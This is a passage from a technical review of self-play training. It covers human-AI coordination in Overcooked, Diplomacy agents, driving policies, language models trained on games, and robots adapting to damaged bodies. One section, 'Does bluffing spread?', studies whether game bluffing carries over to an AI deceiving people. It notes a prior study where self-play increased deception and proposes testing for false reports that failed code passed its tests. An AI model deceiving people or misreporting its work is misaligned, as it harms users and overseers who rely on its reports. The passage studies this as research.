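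Eighty people then played with this agent and several others in two kitchens that it had not trained in. It scored higher than a Fictitious Co-Play agent trained in those kitchens, but lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner partly random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions. People still rated the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to people can score lower when those people play poorly.

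Training in varied kitchens does not remove conventions completely. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, an agent trained by self-play across many layouts scored about half as much as one that had also practised with varied partners.

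Their method, published in November 2026, first trains several agents by self-play, then trains a new agent with early, middle and late versions of them. Both stages use many kitchens. The new agent is also trained to predict what will happen next, which depends partly on its partner's move. Seventy-three people each played one short game with this agent and one with each of five others, in one of the two kitchens Jha and colleagues had used. The new agent had the highest average score, although it had never encountered either kitchen and four of the other agents had trained in them. People also rated it the most adaptable.

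This is the best result with live people so far among agents of this kind that learned without human data. But Zhang and colleagues did not include E3T, the method that scored highest in 2025, so the study does not show whether their agent would beat it. The games also lasted only 200 steps and took place in small kitchens where the agent could see everything and a collision caused only a brief delay.

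### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a harder test, because players must cooperate with some rivals against others. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 of its 34 supply centres wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, and winning without such help is nearly impossible. In "no-press" Diplomacy players cannot talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

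If nobody wins outright, a player with $C_i$ centres scores

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

Players with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score about 66, 23 and 11 per cent. The scores always add up to 100 per cent, so the average player gets 1/7, or 14.3 per cent.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. It became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where the equilibrium guarantee holds. In the full game, its results depended on the other players. A single agent trained on human games did extremely poorly against six DORA agents, but a single DORA agent also did badly against six of the human-trained agents.

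Copies of DORA were hard for an outsider to beat, which suggests that DORA did not simply play Diplomacy badly. Like the driver on the narrow road, it did well only among players who shared its habits. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the game has several equilibria, and that self-play found one that does not fit typical human play.

### A penalty for leaving human play

The same four researchers and four others then built Diplodocus, which learns by self-play but pays a penalty for departing from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, start with an imitator trained on human games, called the anchor policy, $\tau$. Each player then maximizes

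$$u(\pi)-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)},$$

where $u(\pi)$ is the expected score and $\pi(a)$ is the probability of choosing move $a$. The sum is the KL divergence, the same measure that kept the football robots close to their practised skills. It is zero when the policy matches the anchor, and grows quickly when the policy often chooses moves that people rarely make. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

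If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best policy is

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people choose one move, worth 0.20, 90 per cent of the time and another, worth 0.25, 10 per cent of the time. The agent chooses the rarer move about 15 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1 and about 94 per cent of the time with λ = 0.01. If the two moves are worth the same, the agent plays each as often as people do, whatever the value of λ. The penalty therefore has most influence where self-play has no reason to prefer one option, as is the case with conventions.

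Diplodocus uses different penalties for itself and for others. When it plans, it models the other players with a $\lambda$ anywhere from very small to fairly large, so some of them stay close to human habits. It then chooses its own move with a very small $\lambda$, so it plays mainly for score.

The team tested its agents in 200 games against 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was an agent but not which one. The table also gives results from simulated games against a mixture of other programs. The ranks cover the 43 people and agents who played at least five tournament games.

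| Agent | Use of human games in training | Score among programs | Score among people | Rank among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | not tested | – |
| BRBot | Trained to beat imitators | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty during self-play | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| Diplodocus-High | Larger penalty during self-play | 28% | 27% | 1 |

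DNVI first learned to imitate people and then learned by self-play, without a penalty for departing from human play. It became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, and ended up only slightly better than DORA. Starting from human play is evidently not enough if self-play can then drift away from it.

Each agent's score among people has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points. The tournament therefore clearly shows that Diplodocus is better than DORA, but not that it is better than the best people, or even than BRBot. Three expert players also judged the agents' moves without knowing which agent had made them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

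Full Diplomacy also lets players negotiate. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play from scratch would almost certainly not produce English. Meta's Cicero, announced in November 2022, combined a similar planning method with a language model trained on messages from human games. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game.

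### Half an hour of human driving

Driving has the same problem. Gigaflow used many hand-built rewards to steer its cars towards familiar behaviour. Cornelisse and colleagues instead used a very simple reward and a penalty like the one in Diplodocus, a method they call "spiced" self-play. A car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. This reward alone does not stop the car from driving backwards or on the wrong side of the road.

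The team first trained an anchor policy to imitate a small sample of recorded driving, by making the recorded actions as likely as possible. The sample follows the self-driving car that made each recording, since its path is usually the most accurate, and the team counts this as human driving. The team then froze the anchor and trained a new policy from scratch by self-play. Training minimizes

$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_a\tau(a\mid o)\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}\right],$$

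where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, $o$ is what the car observes, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy's network. Suppose the anchor brakes with probability 0.9 in some situation and otherwise keeps going. The sum is about 0.04 if the policy brakes with probability 0.8, but 1.76 if it brakes with probability 0.1.

This version swaps $\tau$ and $\pi$. The Diplomacy penalty mainly discourages moves that people rarely make, whereas this one mainly discourages the policy from ruling out actions that people often take. The observations come from the policy's own driving, so the anchor also guides it in situations missing from the recordings.

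Self-play completed 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on a single graphics processor. The team then tested each policy among replayed traffic in 10,000 new scenes. A scene counts as "clean" if the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Clean scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
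| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the cars also left the road more than twice as often, so the share of clean scenes hardly changed. The benefit is clearer in the severity of the collisions. Without human data, 23 per cent of at-fault collisions changed a car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2 per cent for the spiced policy.

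Some of this improvement may come from slower driving. The spiced cars took an average of 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for the others. Discounting encourages haste, and the anchor counteracts this. The spiced cars also stayed closer to the paths that people had taken, averaging 1.3 metres to the side of them, compared with 2.4 for the other cars. Slower driving alone would not obviously explain this.

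Replayed drivers cannot react, so the test shows only whether a policy fits around what people did on one occasion, while a convention also depends on how drivers respond to each other. Policies trained directly against replayed traffic had at-fault collision rates of only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in this test, but did worse than the spiced policies when all the cars ran the same policy. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that results with replays may not carry over to real roads.

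### How much of the skill came from people?

One reading of these results is that self-play teaches nearly everything and a little human data supplies the rest. Results from imitation alone support this reading. A leading imitation method caused at-fault collisions in 12.5 per cent of scenes when trained on the same half hour of driving, and in 1.6 per cent when trained on 52 days of it. The spiced policies also drove much better than their own anchors, so they cannot have learned most of their skill by copying.

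*Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) splits the learning between self-play and human data in a similar way in Overcooked. Yang and colleagues started their human model from a network that had learned the game by self-play, then adjusted it with human recordings. Because the network could already play, it only had to learn from the recordings how people differ from a near-perfect player. Agents trained with these models cooperated better than agents trained with ordinary imitators, though Yang and colleagues tested them only with simulated people.

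The other reading is that the social part of the skill came from people. DORA trained on a vast number of games without finding human conventions, and DNVI started with those conventions but lost them during self-play. In the narrow-road example, an agent can learn which side people use by watching one driver, but not through any amount of self-play.

The amount of human data is a poor measure of how much it contributed. Suppose traffic depended on 20 separate conventions, each with two equally good options. Self-play could settle on any of about a million combinations (2<sup>20</sup>), but one clear observation of each convention would identify the combination people use. Half an hour of human driving could be a tiny share of the training and still supply all the conventions.

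The two readings are compatible on this point, but Overcooked shows that the second does not always hold. The Fictitious Co-Play agent and its successors trained without human data and still worked well with people, because they could find out during the game which way their partner was going. This works if a partner's habits soon become visible and a first mistake does little harm. On a fast road the first mistake may be a crash, so a car has to know the main conventions, such as which side to drive on, before it meets anyone. Varied training partners cannot teach it these conventions, although they can teach it to adapt.

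It is still uncertain whether the half hour of human driving recordings taught conventions or mostly caution. The team could build another anchor from half an hour of a slow, careful scripted driver and repeat the training. If at-fault collisions fell just as far, caution would explain the improvement. If they fell less, the human recordings must have supplied something more, and tests with live drivers in a simulator could show whether it helps when other drivers can respond.

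## Language models: from small games to other tasks

A language model that has learned tic-tac-toe by self-play can attempt mathematics problems straight afterwards, because both tasks consist of reading and writing text. The problems have no opponent or board, so game tactics don't transfer, but more general habits might, such as checking each case in turn. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported in *SPIRAL* that playing three small games against itself made a model better at mathematics and science questions.

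### How SPIRAL trains a model

The three games are tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources that they value differently. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. A player may then bet a second chip, and the other must call or fold.

Even this game requires a player to think about bluffing. A player who holds the queen and faces a bet loses 1 chip by folding. If the probability that the bettor is bluffing with the jack is $p$, calling earns $2p - 2(1 - p) = 4p - 2$ chips on average. Calling is therefore better than folding whenever $p$ is above 1/4.

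One network plays both sides. On each turn it receives the rules, its role and the current position as text, then writes out its reasoning and a move. The game program carries out the move and passes the turn to the other side. The reward comes only at the end of the game, and is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training makes everything the winning side wrote, including its reasoning, more likely, and everything the losing side wrote less likely.

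The two roles are not equally easy. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so some of its wins say little about how well it reasoned. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the results, called a baseline, for each role $p$ in each game $G$. After a game with result $R_p$, it updates the baseline and calculates the "advantage", which sets how strongly to reinforce the text:

$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow\alpha\,b_{G,p}+(1-\alpha)R_p,\qquad A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}.$$

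If the first player has averaged 0.4 and the second −0.4, a draw counts as about −0.4 for the first player and 0.4 for the second. When Liu and colleagues removed these baselines, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its answers shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

### Gains by model

The team tested five models on eight sets of questions, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores as percentages.

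| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. The two models that already had this training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point.

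Liu and colleagues also replaced the copy with a fixed opponent. Training collapsed against a player that moved at random. Against either of two other language models, the test scores rose at first and then levelled off. The win rate against one of them, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, which the team interprets as a sign that the model had learned to exploit that opponent. The stalled test scores are better evidence of this, because any improving player would win more often against a fixed opponent.

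### Rewarding reasoning that looks general

A model can win at poker with "a king beats a queen", which is no help in algebra, or by listing the cases and comparing their expected values, which might be. SPIRAL rewards both equally if they win. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that this teaches too many game-specific tricks. They have GPT-4 read the games and score the reasoning, then change the advantage to

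$$A_{\text{new}}=A_{\text{game}}\,\varphi+0.2\,\psi.$$

The score φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and reusable the reasoning looks. The score ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent from turn to turn. The model learns nothing from a win by a pure rule of thumb, with φ = 0 and ψ = 0. A loss with φ = 0 and ψ = 1 receives +0.2, so the method can reinforce losing play.

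Stratagem beat the team's own rerun of SPIRAL on most tests, but that rerun scored well below the results that Liu and colleagues had published for the same starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Test | SPIRAL, rerun by the Stratagem team | Stratagem | SPIRAL, original result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 45 | 60.0 | 61.6 |
| Minerva Math | 42.3 | 41.5 | 42.6 |

Of the eight tests that both papers used, Stratagem exceeded the original SPIRAL result on only one, AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, by 0.3 points. The rerun of SPIRAL is the more controlled comparison because the two teams used different hardware and may have scored answers differently, but Stratagem's gain over it may partly reflect a weak rerun.

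Some of the tests are also short. AIME has 30 problems a year, so when Stratagem doubled the untrained model's score from 10 to 20 per cent, the number of correct answers rose from three to six. Removing ψ reduced it to four.

Five human experts also rated Stratagem's reasoning during games as more abstract than SPIRAL's, by 4.06 to 3.24 on a five-point scale. This shows that training on GPT-4's scores made the model write in the intended style, but not that the style causes the better answers.

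### More games, and a larger teacher

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead increased the number of games. One language model invents a game, and another writes the code for it inside one of three templates, based on SPIRAL's three games. The template fixes how rewards and hidden information work, so the generated code cannot corrupt them. A model from a different family then writes its own code for the game from the description alone. If the two versions produce different results from the same random seed and moves, the system rejects the game. This process produced 26 new games and, with changes to rules, board sizes and notation, 336 variants.

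With so many variants, each one comes up too rarely for SPIRAL's running averages to work well. GameSmith plays each sampled variant five times. The baseline for each game is the average of two numbers, the mean result of the other four games and a prediction based on similar variants. If the other four games averaged 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3.

Before playing against itself, the model learns to imitate Qwen3-32B's self-play games. The team compared this with imitating Qwen3-32B on SPIRAL's three games and on reasoning problems that were not games, using equal amounts of text. The table gives average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects.

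| Model | Before training | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's games | GameSmith's games | GameSmith's games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. For Qwen3-4B-Base, 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained came from imitating the teacher. Non-game problems from the same teacher produced nearly as large a gain for that model, and a far larger one for Mistral. Most of the improvement therefore came from copying a stronger model's reasoning, and the games were one of several ways to obtain that reasoning.

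In another control, the team kept the GameSmith prompts and the teacher's moves but removed the teacher's reasoning. Training on the moves without the reasoning hurt all four models. Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8, far below where it started, and the other three models' scores fell even further.

With the number of games played held constant, increasing the families of games from 4 to 23 raised the average score from 59.1 to 63.5. Playing more games mattered much less, since scores stopped rising after about 1,000 games.

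### Could random rewards do the same?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made researchers suspicious of gains like these with *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with the usual reward for correct answers, then replaced that reward with worthless ones. Rewards for correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4, rewards for wrong answers by 24.1, and rewards for merely putting the answer in a box by 13.8. The worthless rewards rarely helped models from the Llama and OLMo families.

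Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code, which it does not run. It gets 60.9 per cent of answers right when it writes code, compared with 28.0 per cent otherwise. Training with any of these rewards raised the share of answers that used code from 65 to about 90 per cent or more. In the 2026 revision of the paper, they trace the effect of random rewards to their algorithm's limit on each update, which happens to favour whatever the model already tends to do.

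Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame leaked test questions instead. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama. Qwen completed no problems this way on a newer test. When the team trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped reliably. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds, however, that worthless rewards can work without leaked questions if the model is already strong at the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares the explanations and considers the question open.

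SPIRAL's gains may not all reflect better reasoning. The largest come from Qwen3 models, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds the same signs of memorized tests in Qwen3-8B. Base models can also score poorly just because the question format is unfamiliar. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outscore the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

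SPIRAL passes that check on two tests. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Base worked examples on the science test GPQA-Diamond and the general test MMLU-Pro, the trained model still scored 9.5 and 11.3 points higher, respectively. Octothinker, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, gained 8.0 points on average, so the effect is not confined to Qwen. The update rule given for SPIRAL also lacks the limit that Shao and colleagues identified.

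Random rewards may need special conditions to work, too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that they help Qwen only when all the training questions come from a narrow area where it is already strong. SPIRAL's training prompts are games, not mathematics. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained a model on a reasoning task without self-play. Random and format-only rewards did not reproduce the transfer to other tests, and both made the model's answers shorter.

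Liu and colleagues cite their experiment with a random opponent as evidence against this explanation. But a random opponent does not make the rewards random, since good play still wins more often. A direct control would keep self-play the same but shuffle the rewards between games. If Qwen and Llama models still improved at mathematics, the improvement would not come from rewarding wins.

Random rewards probably do not explain most of SPIRAL's gain. More likely, the games taught base models to reason at length before they answer, which other training can also teach. That would explain why already trained models gain so little. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started from the finished Qwen3-4B model instead of the base version. SPIRAL's method raised that model's average on seven tests from 60.7 to 63.8, and *MARSHAL*'s own form of self-play raised it to 62.8.

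This kind of transfer may not require self-play either. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 single-player games. The model's score on a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles rose from 56.0 to 63.5 per cent, compared with 62.3 after training on mathematics and 59.0 after training on code. The changes on harder tests of mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive.

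### What reasoning carries over?

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions to find out what their model had learned from the games. Late in training, their model worked case by case in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems involve a gamble.

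These labels are consistent with the idea of transferable habits but cannot prove it, because a model that writes longer solutions will show more of every pattern, whether or not the pattern came from a game. GameSmith's results by subject are also consistent with the idea. Imitating its games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 28.5 points on logic questions, which require deductions from stated rules, but by only 6.7 points on knowledge questions.

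These tests don't measure strategic skill, because each question has one right answer and no opponent tries to stop the model from finding it. Unfamiliar games are a better test of strategy.

### Strategy in unfamiliar games

Liu and colleagues had their models play against Gemini-2.0-Flash in the three training games and three new ones: Snake, the dice game Pig, and Truth and Deception. In Truth and Deception, one player knows which of two statements is true and tries to persuade the other to choose the false one. The "instruct model" is the ordinary version of Qwen3-4B, trained to follow instructions but not to play these games.

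| Game | Base model | Instruct model | SPIRAL, all three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Simple Negotiation | 15.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| Snake (new) | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Pig (new) | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Truth and Deception (new) | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

SPIRAL averages 59.5 per cent, compared with 18.7 for the base model and 57.6 for the instruct model, which had no self-play. Ordinary training therefore produces most of the same improvement. In Pig, players decide when to stop rolling a die, and luck matters so much that nobody should win 99.8 per cent of games against a competent opponent, so Gemini must have played very badly or made invalid moves. SPIRAL's win rates in Snake and in Truth and Deception were 6.4 and 8.5 percentage points higher than the instruct model's, which is modest evidence that strategy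 transferred.

Feng and colleagues report that Stratagem did better still, winning 35 per cent of its Snake matches compared with 15 per cent for their rerun of SPIRAL. They played only ten matches of each game, so the difference is about two matches.

The MARSHAL experiments are a stronger test because they used 1,000 games for each result and opponents that search ahead or play an equilibrium strategy. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, then tested it on a harder, related game for each. Scores rose by up to 28.7 per cent in Leduc hold'em and 22.9 per cent in the larger version of Hanabi. The model's partner in Hanabi was a copy of itself, so that score does not measure how well it would cooperate with an unfamiliar partner who follows other conventions.

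They also compared self-play with training against a fixed expert. The self-play model was worse at tic-tac-toe, the training game, scoring 75.3 when moving first, compared with 88.0 for the model trained against the expert. But its skill transferred better to Connect Four, which neither model had practised, where it scored 30.7 compared with 20.4. A model trained against a fixed expert at Kuhn poker scored exactly 0 in all five other games, which looks more like a failure to produce valid moves than poor strategy.

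Yuan and colleagues then put the trained models into systems where several language models discuss a question before answering. Average scores rose by 3.5 points in a system where the models debate and by 3.0 in one where they cooperate. The largest gain, 10 points on AIME, again amounts to three problems. An analysis of wrong answers in the debating system found 11.5 per cent fewer failures in which models ignored each other or drifted off the task. Avoiding these failures is closer to a social skill than solving mathematics problems is, though all the models in these discussions share the goal of reaching the right answer.

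### Bargaining with people

The instruct model beat the SPIRAL model at only one game, Simple Negotiation, although SPIRAL had trained on it. Even the model trained only on that game won just 39.1 per cent of games. Part of the reason may be an incentive gap, since SPIRAL's rewards make negotiation zero-sum, whereas a real deal usually benefits both sides.

An earlier study varied exactly this and tested the results with people. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used a game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has private values for them. They exchange messages, then each secretly submits the share they want. If the two shares do not fit together, both players get nothing. If the items are worth $X$ to one player and $Y$ to the other, the first player's reward is

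$$R_1=X+\lambda Y.$$

The players share a common goal when λ = 1, care only about their own items when λ = 0, and play a zero-sum game when λ = −1.

In each round, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself and was then trained to imitate the conversations that scored above average. After up to ten rounds, 60 people played 1,175 games against the models and earned money for every point. The model's average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9 with λ = 0 and from 4.6 to 11.6 with λ = 1.

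Almost all of this gain came from completing more deals. The share of λ = 0 games with people that ended in agreement rose from 13.3 per cent before training to 76.5 per cent afterwards. The earlier failures often happened because the model invented items or broke the rules. Among games with people that ended in a deal, the model's score did not rise with more self-play (the correlation was −0.04). About half of the λ = 0 games still missed a result that would have been better for one player and no worse for the other.

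Recorded human play was about as useful as self-play. GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 against people after training on just 300 human games. Adding two rounds of self-play raised the score to 5.7, and a third round lowered it slightly.

The zero-sum version, the only one covered by the equilibrium guarantee, transferred worst. The models learned to reach agreements with copies of themselves, but a habit of accepting whatever a copy proposes does not help with other players. They did not improve against GPT-4, and in early trials with people they routinely failed to reach agreement. Refusing a deal is sometimes correct in this version, because a deal that gives one player +3 gives the other −3, and the second player does better by refusing it and taking 0.

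### Does bluffing spread?

A model that learns to bluff in poker might also learn to mislead people in other settings. SPIRAL partly tests this by training separate models on tic-tac-toe, which has no hidden information, and Kuhn poker, which rewards bluffing. If bluffing transferred, the model trained only on poker should do best at the game Truth and Deception.

Training on poker gave no clear advantage over training on tic-tac-toe in Truth and Deception. Against Gemini, the poker model won 81.6 per cent of games, barely more than the tic-tac-toe model's 79.9 per cent. When the specialists played each other, the poker model came last with 45.4 per cent, behind the tic-tac-toe model with 48.7 and the negotiation model with 55.8. Poker players bluff by betting, but players in Truth and Deception lie by making arguments, which may depend more on skill with words. A player can also win by spotting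 lies, so these win rates do not measure deception alone.

In Deal or No Deal, self-play made messages more accurate. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 check for false statements about a player's values, impossible proposals and broken agreements. The share of messages with such errors fell from 27 to 6 per cent with λ = 0 and from 24 to 4 per cent with λ = 1. Many of the early errors were probably confusion rather than lies, so the drop does not show that self-play reduced deliberate deception. Liao and colleagues contrast this with a 2017 study of the same game, in which self-play increased deceptive behaviour.

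Both results concern deception inside games. The mathematics, knowledge and coding tests used for SPIRAL, Stratagem and GameSmith cannot show whether it spreads beyond games, because lying does not improve scores on them. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on bluffing games and another on games without hidden information, until both were equally good at ordinary tasks. Each copy would then report on its own work in a setting where a false report is rewarded, such as a claim that a failed program had passed its tests.

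## What the agent knows about itself and its opponent

During self-play, whatever an agent learns about itself is also true of its opponent, because both have the same body design and policy. This no longer holds after training. The agent's motors may wear out while its opponent's do not, and the opponent may play in a way that no copy of the agent did during training.

An agent could learn three things in simulation and use them outside it: what its own body can do, how others tend to act, and how to revise either of these during play. Researchers can test which of these it has learned by changing one thing at a time, since winning a match doesn't show this.

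| Knowledge | Test | Result that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own body and abilities | Keep the scene the same and give the agent a different body | It chooses a manoeuvre that suits the new body |
| Expectations about others | Keep the scene the same and move, remove or replace the opponent | It acts differently before the opponent has done anything |
| A procedure for adjusting | Change the body or the opponent during play, or erase the agent's memory | It does worse, then recovers without further training |

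The driving policy of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues receives the size and handling of its own vehicle as input and adapts its maneuvers to them. In scenes that differed only in the vehicle, a slender vehicle squeezed past an obstacle, a compact one made a U-turn, and a larger one made a three-point turn.

### Inferring a changed body

A real robot usually has no accurate list of its own properties, so it has to work them out from what happens when it moves. Its network no longer changes after training, but a policy with memory can carry information from one moment to the next. If $\phi$ is a hidden property such as motor strength, $s_k$ the robot's state at step $k$, $a_k$ its action and $h_t$ everything up to step $t$, then the ideal estimate is

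$$P(\phi\mid h_t)\propto P(\phi)\prod_{k<t}P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k,\phi).$$

Suppose a command moves a healthy arm 10 centimetres and a weak arm 5, with random errors of about 5 centimetres (one standard deviation). A movement of 6 centimetres is 1.35 times as likely from the weak arm. One such movement is little evidence, but after ten in a row the odds are 20 to 1 that the arm is weak. If the simulator varies the arm's strength, training favours a policy whose memory approximates these odds, because it earns more reward. The network does not have to calculate them explicitly.

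In an early demonstration, OpenAI's robot hand learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube without an opponent. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes how the simulator varied its physics more widely as the policy improved. In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand's first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips took about 4 seconds.

The researchers then intervened after the tenth flip and again after the thirtieth. When they erased the policy's memory, the next flip took longer, even though the hand and the cube had not changed, and then the times recovered. When they changed the physics instead, failures also became more common, probably because the memory now held the wrong estimates. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then slowly declined. But the hand never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the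 start, perhaps because its memory still partly reflected the intact hand.

They also trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy started near chance and soon rose above 80 per cent. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50 to 60 per cent, possibly because mass matters less for turning the faces. A probe can show that the memory contains information, but not that the policy uses it. The memory wipe is some evidence that it does, because the hand got slower without its memory.

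All of these tests took place in simulation, but a simpler task, in which the real hand turned a block to requested positions, provides indirect evidence. Across four policies trained with increasingly varied physics, the probe's accuracy for the block's size rose from 68 to 75, 79 and 83 per cent, and the average number of positions reached in a row on the real hand rose from 1.4 to 3.2, 13.3 and 16.0. However, the policies with more varied training also trained for longer, so better self-knowledge may not explain the improved transfer.

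More recently, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) tested this kind of adjustment on real robots in *LocoFormer*. They trained one walking policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots and gave it a memory of up to about 18 seconds. In simulation, it covered 96 per cent of the distance to a goal on ten robot models not used in its training. A policy that received a description of its body but had a memory of little more than a second covered 78 per cent.

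When the team locked a knee of a real four-legged robot as it walked, the robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs within two to three seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it needed seven or eight seconds to find a way to walk. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt, but the policy kept that attempt in memory, and by the third attempt the robot walked steadily. The team reports no success rates for these demonstrations, so it is unclear how reliable the recoveries are.

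Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, use two networks to control a four-legged robot. One estimates the robot's joint limits and trunk weight from the last 0.4 seconds of data, and the other uses these estimates to choose movements. A real robot weighing 15.7 kilograms kept walking with a locked leg and with a 5-kilogram load, while policies without this adjustment failed. Engineers can read the estimates directly, but the network estimates only the properties its designers listed.

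*RoboAda* (November 2026) added a measure of confidence. It calculates what command would have produced the robot's latest movement in a normal body. If the robot sent a command of 1 but moved as if the command had been 0.5, its motor may be at half strength. RoboAda weighs several such explanations by how well they predict new movements. The weights shift within a few short batches of actions if the body has changed, and stay spread out if the errors are random.

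None of these robots had an opponent. A robot footballer whose leg has weakened should change its tactics as well as its walk, for instance by not chasing a ball that its opponent will now reach first. It also should not assume that its opponent has a weak leg too. To test this, researchers could weaken one of two robots during a match and see whether its choices change in the right way.

### What the opponent probes measured

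Researchers have looked for opponent awareness in the football, drone and driving policies. The policies receive different information about other agents, and that information limits what each could have learned to do.

| Policy | Information about others | Memory of what others did earlier | Where the researchers looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football robot | Current position and velocity | None | Simulation and real pitch |
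| Racing drone | Current relative position and velocity | Possible, through a recurrent network | A real overtake |
| Gigaflow driver | Current position, size, direction and speed | None | Simulation |

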